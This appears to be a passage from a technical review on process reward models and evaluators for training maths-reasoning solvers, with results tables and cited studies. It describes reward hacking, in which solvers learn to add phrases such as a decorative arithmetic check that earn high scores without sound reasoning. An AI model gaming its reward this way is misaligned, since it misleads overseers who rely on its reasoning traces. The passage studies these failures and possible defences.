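Using an evaluator to select among traces does not change the solver that writes them. Suppose one trace in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns a high score whether or not the reasoning is right. A set of eight candidates will include such a trace about 0.8% of the time, so the flaw has almost no effect on selection. In reinforcement learning, however, the evaluator's scores reward the solver each time it writes the phrase, and the phrase can spread to every trace. This problem would not show up in the evaluator's average accuracy on the original traces.

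Two evaluators that select equally well can also differ as rewards. Gao and colleagues trained solvers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each trace's reward with the average for its problem. All the solvers received a reward for correct answers, and some also received one from an evaluator. These are the trained solvers' average accuracies on five sets of maths problems:

| Solver | Answers only | With DPO evaluator | With IPVRM |
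| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

Adding the DPO-trained evaluator to training improved two solvers and made two worse. With Qwen3-8B, it chose traces about as well as IPVRM (46.7% and 46.8%), but the solver trained with IPVRM ended up 2 points better. Selection uses only one score per trace, while training uses the score of every token, so dividing the score badly among steps harms training rather than selection.

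Retraining the evaluator as the solver changes, as PRIME does, gives the solver less time to exploit any one flaw, but it can also ruin the evaluator. When Gao and colleagues updated IPVRM on fresh traces without further precautions, its accuracy fell towards chance, and the solver did worse than with a fixed evaluator. This happened because the labels were unbalanced. A problem that the solver nearly always gets right produces almost no wrong traces. Part of their fix is to weight each correct trace by the solver's failure rate on that problem and each wrong trace by its success rate. If the solver gets a problem right 90% of the time, each correct trace gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight.

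More accurate labels don't necessarily make a reward harder to exploit. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared a process reward model trained on true step labels with one trained without labels, using the probabilities that a general language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. Solvers soon learned to exploit the supervised model. They still exploited the unsupervised one, but less often and with less harm, and one 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained with it ended up 4% more accurate than with a reward for correct answers alone. Both evaluators had conventional output layers. DPO-trained evaluators may be easier to exploit if they depend on wording as heavily as Razin and colleagues found, because a solver can change its wording without changing its reasoning.

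An evaluator can also train a solver indirectly, by ranking the solver's traces for DPO. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, did this with models that answer questions about images, using Gemini models as the evaluators. On the MathVista benchmark, a solver gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, six combinations of solver and evaluator gained an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but lost 1.4 on new ones, a small loss for a test of 200 questions. Still, anyone who checked only the training questions would have seen steady progress on both benchmarks. Much of the shortfall wasn't caused by the evaluators, since training on pairs ranked by the true answers raised the score on the new questions by only 0.8 points.

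Lin also shows why reversed pairs do more harm as training goes on. If the solver already favours the correct trace by a margin of M, a reversed pair gets e^M times as much weight in the training update as a correctly ordered one, or about 20 times as much at a margin of 3. Keeping only pairs in which the evaluator was confident about the winner raised the share of correct winners from 52% to as much as 87%. Filtering by the gap between the two scores lowered it to 47%, because a trace can be much better than a very bad one and still be wrong.

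Checking final answers limits how far a solver can drift, but it doesn't keep the reasoning sound. If an evaluator has learned that sound traces often contain a line such as "checking: 22 + 8 = 30", a solver can get a high score by adding that line to every trace, including one that wrongly got the 8 from 3 + 5. The answer is right and the trace looks careful, but a reader would learn less from it about how the solver reached the answer than from a trace written before the training.

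OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes hiding chains of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning as a precaution against this. A grader that never sees the reasoning can't reward it for looking good. Under this rule, none of the evaluators in this section could supply rewards, because they all score the reasoning. They could still choose among finished traces or flag suspect ones for a person to read, provided their scores don't influence training.
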